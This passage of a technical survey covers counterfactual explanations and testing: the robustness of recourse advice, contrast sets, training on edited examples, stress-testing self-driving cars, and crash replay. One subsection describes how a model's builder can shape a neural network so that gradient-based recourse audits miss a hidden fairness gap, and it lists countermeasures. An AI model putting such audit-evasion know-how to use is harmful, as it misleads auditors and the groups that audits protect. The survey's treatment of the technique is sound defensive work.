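| TReX | model multiplicity | 1.00 | 0.70 | 70% |
| PROBE | imprecise execution | 0.60 | 0.34 | 57% |
| APAS | changed model | 0.92 | 0.42 | 46% |

The fourth column shows what Ahmed and colleagues call future validity. Their text defines it as the share of initially valid counterfactuals that remain valid, but their formula divides by all the cases, and the published values match the formula. The last column recalculates the values using the definition in the text. PROBE has the lowest future validity, at 0.34, partly because 40% of its counterfactuals were invalid from the start. Among initially valid counterfactuals, a larger share remained valid for PROBE than for APAS. RBR, CVAS and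 ROAR perform equally well on this recalculated measure.

PROBE's result is also unsurprising, because PROBE guards against imprecise execution and Ahmed and colleagues let it accept an invalidation rate of 35%. LARR, the method from *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, was the only one whose counterfactuals all survived. It uses a prediction of the future model, so a good prediction would give it an advantage. But it found no valid counterfactual for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

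On a linear model, most methods had a future validity of at least 0.98. The test included no ordinary method for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the robust methods gained. It covered at most 50 applicants, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 is at most three people. Kostrzewa and colleagues cite other comparisons in which ROAR and RBR were not very robust. This test does little to contradict them, since a quarter of ROAR's valid advice failed.

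### Similar people, different advice

Advice can also be inconsistent between similar applicants, even when the model stays the same. The decision tree from earlier approves anyone who earns at least $60,000, and anyone who has no missed payments and at least 4 years in the job. Suppose two applicants each have 2 years in the job and one missed payment. The one who earns $35,100 is advised to earn $24,900 more. The other, who earns $34,900, is advised to clear the missed payment and stay in the job 2 more years.

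Both counterfactuals are valid and as close as possible, but the second applicant could reasonably ask why a difference of $200 matters so much. A method that always returns the single closest counterfactual can't avoid such jumps, because at some income the two options are equally far away. Offering both options to both applicants removes the jump. Jiang and colleagues describe a method based on this idea and prove that, under some assumptions, similar people get sets containing similar counterfactuals.

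### When a model hides cheaper recourse from an audit

Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone who trains a model can exploit this sensitivity. According to Jiang and colleagues, a neural network can be trained so that members of a favoured group always get easier recourse than members of a protected group, and so that a small change to the input drastically changes how hard recourse is. An audit that runs the search only on the original inputs could therefore miss the easier route open to the favoured group, overestimate how hard recourse is for that group, and find little difference between the two groups.

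The trick works on gradient searches, which stop at a nearby local minimum. The model's builder can shape its output to influence which minimum the search reaches from a given starting point. The distance the search reports then depends more on the path it took than on how far away the closest counterfactual is. The same weakness could mislead an auditor even if no one intended to deceive.

Jiang and colleagues list countermeasures such as starting the search from random points, searching over fewer features and using a smaller model. An auditor can also alter each person's data slightly, repeat the search and compare how much the distance to the counterfactual falls in each group. An exact solver would be safer still, because a proven minimum distance doesn't depend on where a search began. Even if the solver runs out of time, a gap between the groups that is larger than the remaining uncertainty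 can't be caused by the search.

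## Testing and training models on counterfactual inputs

An engineer can run the same searches to measure a model's robustness by finding out how easily changes to the input make it fail. For this purpose, the changes don't have to be ones that anyone could carry out.

### Distance to the decision boundary

For a linear model, the L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is |z| / ‖w‖, where z is the input's score and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This distance measures the model's robustness for that input. The formula holds because moving the input a length t in the direction of the weights changes the score by t‖w‖, and no other move of that length changes it more.

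With features scaled by their MADs, the loan model's weights are 0.6, 1.5 and −1, so ‖w‖ is 1.9. The refused applicant, with a score of −1.4, is therefore 1.4/1.9 = 0.74 from the boundary, the same distance that the L2 search found. An applicant with a score of −0.6 is 0.32 away, and the typical approved applicant, with a score of +1.4, is 0.74 away. The average of the three distances is 0.60. Dividing by ‖w‖ matters because doubling all the weights and the constant would double every score without moving the boundary. The refused applicant's approval probability would fall from 0.20 to 0.06, making the model look more confident, although the applicant would be no farther from the boundary.

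Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, extend this to any model with the CERScore, the average distance between cases and the closest counterfactuals they can find. Their genetic algorithm starts from random inputs that already get a different decision and evolves them towards the original. To compare models trained on different data, they divide the score by the average distance between two cases of the same class. On a small dataset of iris flowers, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network all had an accuracy of 95.67%, but their normalised scores were 0.13, 0.24 and 0.24. On average, the tree's decisions changed when inputs moved about half as far as the other models required.

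For images, Sharma and colleagues measure distance as 1 divided by a standard index of visual similarity, so identical images are at a distance of 1. Across 5,000 photographs, the image classifiers Inception-v3, MobileNet and ResNet-50 scored 1.17, 1.08 and 1.06. An earlier score that requires the models' gradients ranks them in the same order. This agreement is weak confirmation, because two random rankings of three models match one time in six, and the confidence intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap.

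An average distance can also hide the cases that matter most, those near the decision boundary. A model with every case 0.60 from the boundary has the same score as one with half its cases at 0.05 and half at 1.15, but noise in the data would change far more of the second model's decisions.

### Upper and lower bounds

A search can miss the closest counterfactual, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that makes the model fail. The CERScore is an average of such bounds, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, if the closest failures of models A and B are at distances 0.5 and 0.7, but the search finds only failures at 0.9 and 0.75, an engineer comparing the scores would choose A even though B is more robust.

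Formal verification gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual by proving that no input within that distance changes the decision. If each scaled feature in the loan model can move by up to r in either direction, the refused applicant's score can rise by at most (0.6 + 1.5 + 1)r = 3.1r, so the refusal is certain to stand if r is below 1.4/3.1, or about 0.45. For a neural network, a verifier can calculate interval bounds as in the test for retrained models, but with the weights fixed and the inputs varying. These bounds are loose, so the distance it can prove safe is often smaller than the true safe distance.

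Even an exact distance to the nearest counterfactual can mislead, because it does not measure whether the decision *should* change. A model that refused every applicant would have no counterfactuals and would count as perfectly robust. To test whether a model's decisions change when they should, someone has to supply the correct answers for the altered inputs.

### Edited test sets

A *contrast set* is a group of inputs that are very similar to a test case but usually have a different correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write these sets for ten language datasets. For example, if a sentence correctly says that two dogs in a photograph are facing each other, changing "two" to "three" makes it false.

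Ordinary test sets share accidental patterns with the training data. For example, SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in its implied sentences, so a model can score well by noticing them. A small edit changes the answer while leaving most such patterns in place. Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits without consulting a model, so that the test wouldn't be tailored to one model. For most datasets, writing 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours.

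Their main measure, *consistency*, is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and all its edits right. Suppose a model labels 100 pairs of texts as positive or negative, and each edit reverses the correct label:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 58 | 32 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

An ordinary test would report only the 90% accuracy on the originals. If the edited texts are no harder than the originals, the 65% accuracy on them suggests that the model relies partly on patterns that the edits break. Consistency is 58%. In 39 pairs (32 plus 7), the model gave both texts the same label, although the edit should have reversed the answer. In the remaining 3 pairs, the model changed its answer but was wrong both times.

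If errors on originals and edits were unrelated, we would expect the model to get both right in about 58 or 59 pairs. Consistency therefore adds little information beyond the two accuracies in this example, and the main finding is the 25-point drop. If the edits had left the correct label unchanged, the 39 pairs would instead be ones where an irrelevant edit changed the model's answer.

Here are four of the results from Gardner and colleagues, all for models of 2020 or earlier:

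| Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency figures aren't comparable between tasks, because the yes-or-no questions have almost five edits per set and the film reviews only one. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", the final phrase belongs to "ate", but in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs", it belongs to "spaghetti". The parser in the last row nearly always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase was, even though it scored 95.7 on a standard test.

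Gardner and colleagues took part of the test themselves, each on examples that others had written, to find out whether the edited examples were simply harder. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On questions about whom a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so harder questions may explain some of the model's 15-point drop on that task.

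Contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. This limits what we can conclude from a frontier language model's perfect score in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell misogynistic abuse from posts that only mention or condemn it. The posts are in mixed Hindi and English. Simpler models scored between 0.68 and 0.93, with a consistency of at most 0.82, so the test can still distinguish weak models from strong ones even though it no longer finds faults in the strongest.

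Recent models do less well in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), which measures how often a group of language models agree on slightly edited problems. When an edit reversed the sense of one word, strong agreement was 62% if the problem included a descriptive name and 67% if it didn't, but 39% when the two versions were pooled. Pooling is a stricter test because more answers have to agree, and models can agree on a wrong answer. Still, the drop suggests that some models followed the familiar name instead of the edited instructions.

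### Editing images through their captions

No one can easily specify an edit to a photograph by its pixels, but changing a word in its caption is simple. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, use this to test image classifiers:

1. One model writes a caption for a test image.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as a painting.
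3. A diffusion model redraws the image to match the new caption while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original.
4. The classifier labels both images, and the average drop in accuracy measures its sensitivity to that kind of change.

The language model learned to make these edits from about 600 examples and then produced about 35,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Unlike in most contrast sets, the correct label stays the same, so a classifier that was right before the edit is wrong if its answer changes. ResNet-50, for example, correctly recognised a dog sled but was highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs pulling it. Prabhu and colleagues report significant and consistent drops in accuracy across a range of classifiers.

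### Changing only a protected attribute

To test for discrimination, an engineer can change only a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and count the decisions that change. She should also record the direction of each change. If changing "man" to "woman" turns 20 approvals into refusals and 18 refusals into approvals, gender affected 38 decisions even though the number of approvals falls by only two.

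Sharma and colleagues test for unfairness less directly, by searching for each person's closest counterfactual twice, first with race or gender fixed and then with it free to change. If the second counterfactual is much closer, they count this as evidence that the model was unfair to that person. For one person with an unfavourable income prediction, letting race change cut the distance from about 1.59 to 1.15. For another, the distance stayed at 1.23, which they took as a sign of fairness.

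An unchanged distance doesn't prove fairness, though. Someone whose race the model already favours gains nothing by changing it, so her distance would stay the same even if the model were heavily biased.

A model that never receives race as an input passes both tests, although it may still treat racial groups differently by using postcodes. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compare groups by their average distance to a counterfactual, which they call the *burden*. On US census data, the burden was higher for Black people and for those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining groups. But a group's burden can also be higher because its refused members have weaker applications, so a difference doesn't prove that the model used race or a stand-in for it.

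### Checking that the edit changed nothing else

A change in the classifier's decision is evidence about the effect of the dogs' breed only if nothing else in the picture changed. Prabhu and colleagues discard caption edits that are too close in meaning to the correct label, since these might replace the object the classifier is supposed to find. They then use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, to check that the image changed in the same direction as the caption.

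CLIP may miss a change that affects the classifier, so as a control, the engineer can also test the classifier on images redrawn with their captions unchanged. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76% on these images and to 65% on images redrawn with a new breed, the redrawing alone accounts for 4 of the 15 points. A neutral rewording can serve as the control for text.

Human edits also leave detectable traces. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and the reverse. A BERT classifier distinguished the edited reviews from the originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, had three other workers check each new label, and discarded about 9% of that data.

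An edit can also change too little. Kaushik and colleagues describe earlier work that swapped gendered words but left names unchanged, which can produce sentences like "John lost her keys." If a model's answer changes on such a sentence, the cause may be the mismatch between name and pronoun rather than gender.

### Tracing a changed decision to one feature

CERTIFAI's search minimises only distance, and *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises it for ignoring sparsity. If a counterfactual changes six features, an engineer can't tell from it alone which of them were responsible for the changed prediction. Restoring the features one at a time narrows the possibilities for that case, but the engineer needs many cases to find out whether the model depends on a feature in general.

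In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) measure a feature's necessity and sufficiency in models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. Necessity is the share of changes to that feature alone that alter the decision. To measure sufficiency, they copy the feature's value from a reference case into cases with a different decision and count how many switch to the reference's decision.

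Suppose the classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves does so in 60 photographs with snow, and replacing the snow with grass corrects 50 of these mistakes. Snow is then necessary for 83% of them. Suppose also that adding snow to 100 correctly labelled photographs of huskies on grass makes the classifier label 35 of them as wolves. Snow is sufficient only 35% of the time, so it usually causes the mistake only in combination with something else, perhaps the dog's colour.

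Both counts assume that features can vary independently, but income and years in a job often can't. They also can't show whether the classifier's dependence on a feature is a fault. The shape of the dog's muzzle might get the same counts as the snow, and only someone who knows about dogs can say which the classifier should use.

The usual fix is to add correctly labelled images of huskies in snow and wolves on grass to the training data, so that snow no longer predicts the animal. The engineer then has to test the new model on photographs she didn't edit with the same tool, in case the model has only learned to recognise the tool's traces. With tabular data, she could delete the misleading feature instead, but the model may recover much of the same information from correlated features.

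### Training on edited examples

Kaushik and colleagues tested this repair on text. They asked workers to change each review just enough to reverse its sentiment while keeping it coherent. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65. This produced 1,707 edited reviews for training. The table shows the percentage of reviews that two of their classifiers labelled correctly. The only input to the support vector machine (SVM) is which words a review contains.

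| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same amount of data. Training on the mixture lowers accuracy by 1 or 2 points on original reviews and raises it on edited ones by 9 points for BERT and 33 for the SVM. A model trained on edited reviews has an advantage on other edited reviews, so its results on unrelated text are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five classifiers and these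 three sources.

The edits work by breaking accidental correlations. Suppose "romantic" appears in 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. The editors reverse each review's sentiment but keep that word, because it expresses no opinion. With the edited copies added, "romantic" appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so the word alone no longer predicts sentiment. In the actual data, "romantic" and "horror" were among the words that lost their influence this way.

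### When narrow edits hurt

A model trained on edited examples also learns to ignore relevant words that the editors leave unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a picture described as showing two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating" follows from this description. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, the number is the same in both versions, and the model learns to ignore numbers.

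Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that such partial editing can be worse than none. In their setting, where relevant and spurious features start out equally informative, it increases the error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. They also tested the idea with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. Each model trained on 1,400 examples, either all ordinary or half ordinary and half edited in one particular way. The columns show accuracy on different kinds of edits:

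| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negations. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest of the three kinds of edits, caused the smallest losses. When Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edits without adding examples, accuracy on a different dataset improved.

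Edited data can also strengthen an accidental pattern. People often make a sentence contradict another by adding "not", so the edited data linked negation to contradiction even more closely than the original data did. On a test designed to expose reliance on this pattern, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He saw a benefit only below about 2,000 examples, and it depended on the model. With small training sets of equal size, BERT scored 60.2% on the other dataset when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on unedited data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. RoBERTa had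 been pretrained on more text and may already have learned most of what it could from the edits.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the gains on film reviews. Reversing a long review means changing many expressions of opinion, so the edits cover much of what conveys the reviewer's opinion. Reversing a short sentence often takes a change of one word, and hurried workers are likely to keep making the same kind of edit. Edited data seems most useful when there are few examples and the edits are varied.

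Language models can produce varied edits more cheaply than people can. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) had a model rewrite film reviews more freely instead of making the smallest possible change. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) applies the idea to pairs of images and captions. Adding 20,892 machine-made examples to the training data improved the matching of images to text, even on data like the original training set, where earlier work had sometimes found losses. Removing the examples that human annotators had labelled incorrectly made little difference. Such errors would matter more in a test set, where a wrong label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

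### Training for a larger margin

Another approach uses the distance to the decision boundary during training, without any edited examples. *Generalizability through Explainability* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) links this distance to *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. An overfitted boundary winds between individual training cases, so they tend to lie close to it. In one neural network trained on water quality data, the average distance began to shrink as the loss on unseen cases rose.

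Their method, CF-Reg, therefore minimises

training loss − α × average distance to the counterfactual

where α sets how much the distance counts. For a linear model, the distance comes from the formula for Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual, which reduces to |z| / ‖w‖ when the target is the boundary and the search has no penalty on distance. For a neural network, they use a linear approximation around each case.

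CF-Reg had the highest average accuracy in four of five comparisons with standard ways of preventing overfitting. Only one gain is clear, from 67.6% to 69.2% for logistic regression on the water data. The other gains are no larger than about one standard deviation between runs. Training an image classifier with CF-Reg took about 3.5 times as long as training it with no method for preventing overfitting.

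The extra term rewards distance from the boundary even for cases on the wrong side of it, and only the ordinary loss pushes those toward the correct side. This may be why accuracy dropped suddenly in one experiment when α became too large. A wide margin protects a decision against noise, but it isn't always desirable. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and to classify both versions correctly, a model needs a boundary between two nearly identical texts.

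## Generating scenarios for systems that act over time

A loan model makes one decision about each application, but a self-driving car makes many decisions a second, and each one changes what it meets next. If the car slows down for a child at the kerb, she may start to cross when she might otherwise have waited. Because an early choice may cause trouble only several seconds later, an engineer testing the car has to vary a whole course of events.

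A tester cannot try every course of events. If a simulated child can stand still or step in one of four directions, twice a second for ten seconds, she has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible paths. If the car drives well, very few of them end in a collision. But a tester who controls everything around the car can always make it crash, for example by having the child run out a metre in front of it. A failure like that reveals little about the car, so the tester needs to know how likely a failure is as well as how bad it is. Scenario searches therefore usually rank results by probability, whereas the loan searches ranked counterfactuals by distance.

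### The parts of a scenario test

| Part | In the driving test |
|---|---|
| Scenario description | A wet road, a parked van, a car approaching, a child behind the van |
| Simulator | Computes the next moment from the current one and from what everybody does |
| Failure criterion | The car touches the child |
| Probability model | How likely the child is to step out at each moment, and how large sensor errors tend to be |
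| Search | Chooses the child's movements and the sensor errors |

The car makes its own decisions throughout, and the search controls its surroundings. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) lists sensor noise, the braking and acceleration of nearby vehicles, and pedestrian movements as things a search might control.

An overly broad failure criterion can make the search useless. If any contact counts as a failure, for example, the search may return cases in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists a tighter definition of failure as future work, along with more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

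### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents a method for finding the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

max over a₀, …, a_t: P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here a₀ to a_t are the choices the search makes for the surroundings, s₀ to s_t are the resulting states of the simulation, and E is the set of failure states.

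Suppose the car hits the child in two simulated runs. In one, she steps out (a 1 in 100 chance) and the sensor misses her in three successive frames (1 in 10 each), for a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. In the other, she sprints out just ahead of the car, which has a probability of 1 in a million. If everything else in the two runs is equally likely, the method ranks the first run higher. An engineer can also do more about that run, because it involves a sensor fault.

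The search is a program trained by reinforcement learning. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so the program can collect its reward step by step:

```
repeat
    reset the simulator,  total ← 0
    repeat until a failure occurs or time runs out
        choose the child's movement and the sensor error
        run one step, letting the car react
        total ← total + log(probability of those choices)
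    if there was no failure
        total ← total − α − β × (distance by which the car missed her)
    adjust the way of choosing to make high totals more common
until the budget runs out
return the failure with the highest total
```

The first run above totals about −11.5 and the second −13.8. The penalty α has to be large, or the search would return likely runs in which no failure occurs. The last term guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure.

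Like a black-box search on the loan model, the method needs no access to the internals of the system it tests. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) requires only that the simulator return the likelihood of the chosen actions and whether a failure has occurred. Lee used the method to search for the most likely near misses in the air involving a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. He also describes a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which would help an engineer find what an update has broken.

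Early applications used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and explores the promising branches further. In the 2019 work on autonomous vehicles, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to make the choices, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it used less computation.

But the most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose it has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and another failure has 1,000 variants with a probability of 1 in 100 million each. Together, the variants are 100 times as likely as the failure that the search returns. An engineer who wants to know whether the car is safe enough has to estimate the total probability of failure.

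### Estimating how often failures happen

The obvious estimate is the share of ordinary simulated runs that fail. With N runs and a true failure rate of p, its relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√((1 − p) / (pN))

If the car fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs, enough to see around 100 failures. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also gives a figure of 10 million runs, for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a relative error of 1%, which follows the same formula.

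*Importance sampling* makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. The tester draws runs from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which children step out more often and sensors are worse. The tester then weights each failure by its probability in the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose 10% of runs fail under the proposal, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimate still averages 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, but its relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × N)), which reaches 10% after 900 runs instead of 10 million.

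In theory, one run could be enough to estimate the failure rate. The best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities, so every run has a weight equal to the failure rate. But as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out, constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate.

More seriously, the proposal can miss a kind of failure. Suppose 6 of the 10 failures in a million runs involve a child stepping out and 4 involve low sun that blinds the camera. If the proposal never includes low sun, the estimate settles at 6 in a million. The calculated error shrinks as usual, so the tester has no sign that the estimate leaves out 40% of the risk.

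A proposal that includes low sun too rarely causes a different problem. Its estimates are correct on average over a great many tests, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. Suppose it produces the camera failure in 1 of every 10,000 runs, so that each such failure has a weight of 0.04. A test with 900 runs has a 91% chance of containing no camera failures, and its estimate will then be about 6 in a million. If the test contains one, the estimate jumps to about 50 in a million, five times the true rate.

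A program trained to find the most likely failure makes a poor proposal distribution for estimating the probability of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a program that maximises a reward can concentrate on one kind of failure, while an efficient estimate often has to cover several.

Long runs are difficult even when the proposal covers every possible failure. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so small variations multiply. If the weights at each of 100 steps average 1 and vary independently with a variance of 0.1, the variance for the whole run is 1.1^100 − 1, or about 14,000. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the proposal depend on the current state. Such a proposal could make sensor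 errors more common only when a child is near, and keep the weights close to 1 at other steps. They fit the proposal by minimising a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises leaving out possible failures. On four systems, they report more accurate estimates than those from plain simulation or earlier importance sampling.

With *splitting*, the tester doesn't have to design a proposal. The tester first estimates how often the car passes within, say, 8 metres of the child, then copies the runs that got that close and continues them with new random events to see how many get within 4 metres. The tester repeats this step for 2 metres, 1 metre and contact. If 1 run in 10 reaches the next distance at each of the five stages, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 21% in the ideal case, while 5,000 plain runs would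 have a 95% chance of containing no failure.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures how close each run comes to breaking a rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. It reports better results than plain simulation and two forms of importance sampling. Splitting can still miss a failure that gives no warning, such as a camera failure while the car is keeping a safe distance.

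### Whether the simulated world is realistic

All these estimates depend on the probability model. If real children step out ten times as often as simulated ones, the estimate for that failure will be about ten times too low. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

Test scenarios for self-driving cars are better based on recorded traffic than on guesswork. Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) used recorded driving to model ordinary traffic and trained the vehicles around the car being tested to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data because the program learned almost nothing about crashes from them. They reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

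A generative model can learn whole traffic scenes, in which vehicles and pedestrians react to one another. It may reproduce normal speeds and gaps between vehicles well but still be wrong about the rare events that matter most. If an event occurs once in 100,000 scenes, a million recorded scenes contain about 10 examples, and chance alone makes a count that small uncertain by about a third. So if a model generates realistic ordinary traffic, that is only weak evidence that its crashes are realistic or occur at the right rate.

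The simulator's physics matters too, but detailed simulation takes a lot of computation. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for failures in a crude simulator first. They then adapt each failure to a detailed simulator with the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a known run and gradually moves the starting point earlier. Their case studies cover differences between simulators such as the length of a time step, and they also demonstrate stress testing on DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by NVIDIA. How much computation the method saves depends on the two simulators failing in similar ways. A failure that arises only from detailed sensor effects would never appear in the crude simulator, so the backward algorithm would have no known run to start from.

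### Replaying a recorded case

A *counterfactual replay* reruns a recorded case with one factor changed and the rest held fixed. Suppose a car on a wet road hit a child who was hidden behind a parked van. An investigator could rerun the case on a dry road, and then on the wet road without the van. If the car stops in time only in the second replay, the blocked view contributed to the collision, and a dry road alone would not have prevented it.

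The replay has to reuse the original chance events, much as Ravfogel and colleagues reused the noise behind a language model's text. If the simulator generates new random movements for the child, she may stay on the pavement and avoid the collision for a reason unrelated to the van. But fixing her exact path can also be wrong, since without the van she might have seen the car and waited. The investigator needs a model of how she would have reacted, and the conclusion depends on how accurate that model is.

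The changed factor can also be the driver. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) replaced human drivers with software from Waymo, the self-driving car company they worked for. They cite estimates that measuring how well such software prevents fatal crashes would take more than 10 billion miles of driving. Waymo had driven only 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019, without a severe crash.

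They instead reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. They put the software in the place of one driver at a time, for a total of 91 simulations. In 52 of them it replaced the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected manoeuvre, and in 39 the *responder*, who had to react. Scanlon and colleagues report these results:

| Role | Crash avoided | Less severe | About the same |
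|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the crashes that stayed about the same, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is partly expected, because software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights won't start a crash that began with a human breaking them. The sample also includes only crashes that humans had, so it leaves out any that people would avoid but the software would cause. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of all such cases, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

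Scanlon and colleagues say the study isn't a comprehensive estimate of safety. Each simulation produces a single outcome and doesn't allow for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's behaviour. The study also compares the software with the people who crashed rather than with an attentive driver. Another of their studies, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, uses a model of human driving behaviour as the benchmark.

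### Replay as evidence of intent

After a collision, a court might want to know whether the car's software was trying to cause it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, looks for evidence by comparing the software with other ways of driving from the same position. It uses two measures:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision that any comparable driver could bring about from that position, and P_car is the probability with the software in control. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the agency (P_max − P_min) is 0.8 and the quotient (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) is 0.75, so the software drives much like someone who wants a collision. If P_max is 0.91 and P_min is 0.89, the driver hardly affects the chance of a collision, and a high quotient is weak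 evidence that the software is steering toward one. Averages over several moments therefore give more weight to the moments with more agency.

In the thesis's example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient over the recorded events is 0.73, but the agency is only 0.18, well below the threshold of 0.5 that Cano Córdoba requires for a conclusion. The method then keeps the recorded positions and speeds but varies the surroundings: how slippery the road is and where, whether the truck is there, and how cautious the pedestrian is. It adds such variants, five at a time, until the averages cross the thresholds or it reaches a limit. Three simulated drivers gave these results:

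| Driver | Cases examined | Agency | Intention quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | evidence of no intent |

The variants show how the software would act from the recorded position in circumstances where its choices matter more. They can't show which condition caused the collision, because they change several at once. They also don't show what would have happened without the truck, because a cautious driver with a clear view might have slowed down long before reaching that position.

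Cano Córdoba designed both the collision and the drivers, so the experiment shows that the measure can recover a known design but not that it would match a court's judgement. The method also needs a complete model of the surroundings and a known action for every state, so a neural network would first have to be translated into that form.

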